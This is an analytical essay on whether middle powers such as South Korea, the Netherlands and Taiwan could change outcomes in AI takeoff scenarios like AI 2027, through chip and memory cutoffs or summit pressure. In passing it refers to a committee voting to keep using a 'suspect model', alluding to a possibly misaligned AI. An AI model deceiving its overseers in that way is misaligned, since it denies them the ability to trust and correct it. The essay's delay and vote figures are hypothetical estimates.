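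Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines gives almost no leverage in this scenario, because superintelligence is only about four months away. Threatening to withhold memory gives more. Suppose a memory cutoff stopped all new AI chips at once, with no stocks to draw on. At a progress multiplier of 3, better algorithms provide three quarters of progress and additional compute provides the rest. Progress would therefore slow by a quarter, and the last four months would take a little over five, a delay of about six weeks. The delay would be shorter in practice, because manufacturers have stocks and the multiplier keeps rising.

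A six-week delay would not stop the race, but the allies are asking Washington for only a small concession. In the original story, the White House already gives its Five Eyes partners limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3. Extending the offer to South Korea and the Netherlands would hurt the United States less than any delay. Leicht expects that superpowers may propose such bargains themselves, offering exclusive access to AI in return for a country's resources or manufacturing capacity.

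In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, the United States threatens Europe instead, and Europe gives in. The outcome differs mostly because the American threat takes effect sooner. European companies would feel the loss of American AI the same day, whereas American developers would take weeks or months to feel a shortage of memory. In a fast takeoff, that gives the United States the advantage. The allies would do best to make their demand before their economies came to depend on American AI.

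A deal would probably change who benefits, but not which country leads or how the scenario ends. The allies would be in a much stronger position over a five-year takeoff, because a ban on new chipmaking machines could delay AGI by years, and the American lead would shrink if China's own factories kept running.

Even the modest deal in a fast takeoff would require Britain to learn about a model that OpenBrain has no duty to share, and to pass the information on without losing American trust. South Korea would have to act before Washington made it a separate offer. It would also have to prepare the export rules before May, despite having no obvious reason to at that point.

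### *AI 2027* with the chip suppliers at the summit

In the scenario, European leaders hold summits in October 2027 to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The third thought experiment adds Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together with the Netherlands, they promise to stop supplying AI chips and memory to any country that refuses to pause.

Taiwan would be difficult to include in the talks, because the Chinese government does not recognize Taiwan's government and would be unlikely to negotiate with it. Taiwanese officials would probably have to make their promise from Taipei.

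With about two months left, an immediate halt in new chips would still leave 87% of the compute that would otherwise exist. The summit could change the ending only by influencing the committee that votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect model. Two of the six would have to change their minds. If the summit gave each of the six an independent 10% chance of switching, the vote would go the other way about 11% of the time, rising to about 34% if each had a 20% chance. These probabilities are invented, and committee members influence one another, but the example shows that a fairly small amount of pressure could matter when a vote is this close.

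The committee's best reason to continue is that China might secretly continue too. In Arms Race, the United States rejects a pause for this reason, although a few European states support one. The chip suppliers could help address this concern in a way that other governments could not, because their sales records would show where most of the world's AI chips went and inspectors in their factories could count new ones. The records would still miss smuggled chips and chips made in China, so they would show more about American compute than Chinese compute.

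The threat could also backfire. If committee members expected to run short of chips, they might decide to finish the race while they still had enough.

Recent diplomacy gives little reason for optimism. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman describes a November summit in Shenzhen at which the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed on nothing significant. Rachman thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings is more hopeful about middle powers that act together, but it is discussing how they can keep a choice of technology, which is much easier than stopping an arms race.

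The close vote is also partly a literary device that lets one story have two endings. If the real vote were 9–1, the chip suppliers could attend every summit without changing the outcome.

| Change to *AI 2027* | Nine-month takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth of OpenBrain's compute in Abu Dhabi | Timing moves by about a month; the ending could change if someone attacks the site | Little effect, unless the Gulf's share keeps up as the total grows |
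| Allies demand access in return for memory and machines | Distribution changes; timing moves by up to six weeks if talks fail | Timing changes by years, and possibly the leader |
| Chip suppliers join the summit | The ending changes if two committee members switch | Timing and the ending change, because the cutoff itself would hurt |

### What each extra country costs

Each country with a real choice multiplies the number of possible scenarios. Adding one yes-or-no question for each of five countries would have increased the Centre for Future Generations' 512 combinations to 16,384. Its team already found 512 difficult to handle and used its own judgment to reduce the number.

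Each added country also makes the scenario as a whole less likely to be right. Suppose an author is 80% confident about each of five governments' independent choices. The chance that all five predictions are right is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Details about countries with minor roles are easy to get wrong, too. In Big AI, European gigafactories start to open in early 2026 and match the largest American data centers. The real ones will open in 2028 at the earliest.

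Adding a country also gives the author more room for wishful thinking, which is the hardest drawback to measure. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote the ending in which the EU becomes the world's AI inspector and then a third great power. The team had first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and added this ending after feedback from its experts. They may well have been right that a long standoff is plausible. But the think tank chose scenarios for their usefulness to policymakers and gave no odds, so readers can't tell whether the ending is likely or merely interesting to European officials. In most of the other endings, however, Europe lags, gives in or makes no difference.

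Leaving countries out can be wishful as well. An American author may find it convenient to assume that allies will keep delivering whatever happens.

### When a country earns a place

The Centre for Future Generations kept a factor only if it could change major decisions and did not mostly follow from another factor. The same two tests work for countries, with a third for time. A country should get a place in a scenario if its government could plausibly make a choice that

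- changes the leader, the ending or the distribution of benefits, or moves the timing by more than the leader's margin over its rival;
- does not simply follow from what Washington or Beijing has decided;
- takes effect before the story ends, and before either superpower can undo it.

Comparing a delay with the leader's margin over its rivals excludes small delays. Forecasters disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, so a six-week delay is negligible unless it affects only one side of a close race.

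To apply the rule, an author can add the country's most disruptive plausible choice to the story and see how much changes. A scenario with a nine-month takeoff should include South Korea, because it could trade its memory chips for access to the best models, and Russia, because it has missiles and its own reasons to use them. That scenario can leave out the Netherlands, which would clearly belong in one where the takeoff lasted five years. It can also leave out the United Arab Emirates if the country hosts only a fifth of a gigawatt of data center capacity, but a scenario set in 2030 with a finished campus would need to include it.

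A scenario can still include a country that fails to get what it wants. One sentence can state the government's goal and why it couldn't achieve it, as *AI 2027* does when it explains why the British government still doesn't know about Agent-3 in May 2027.
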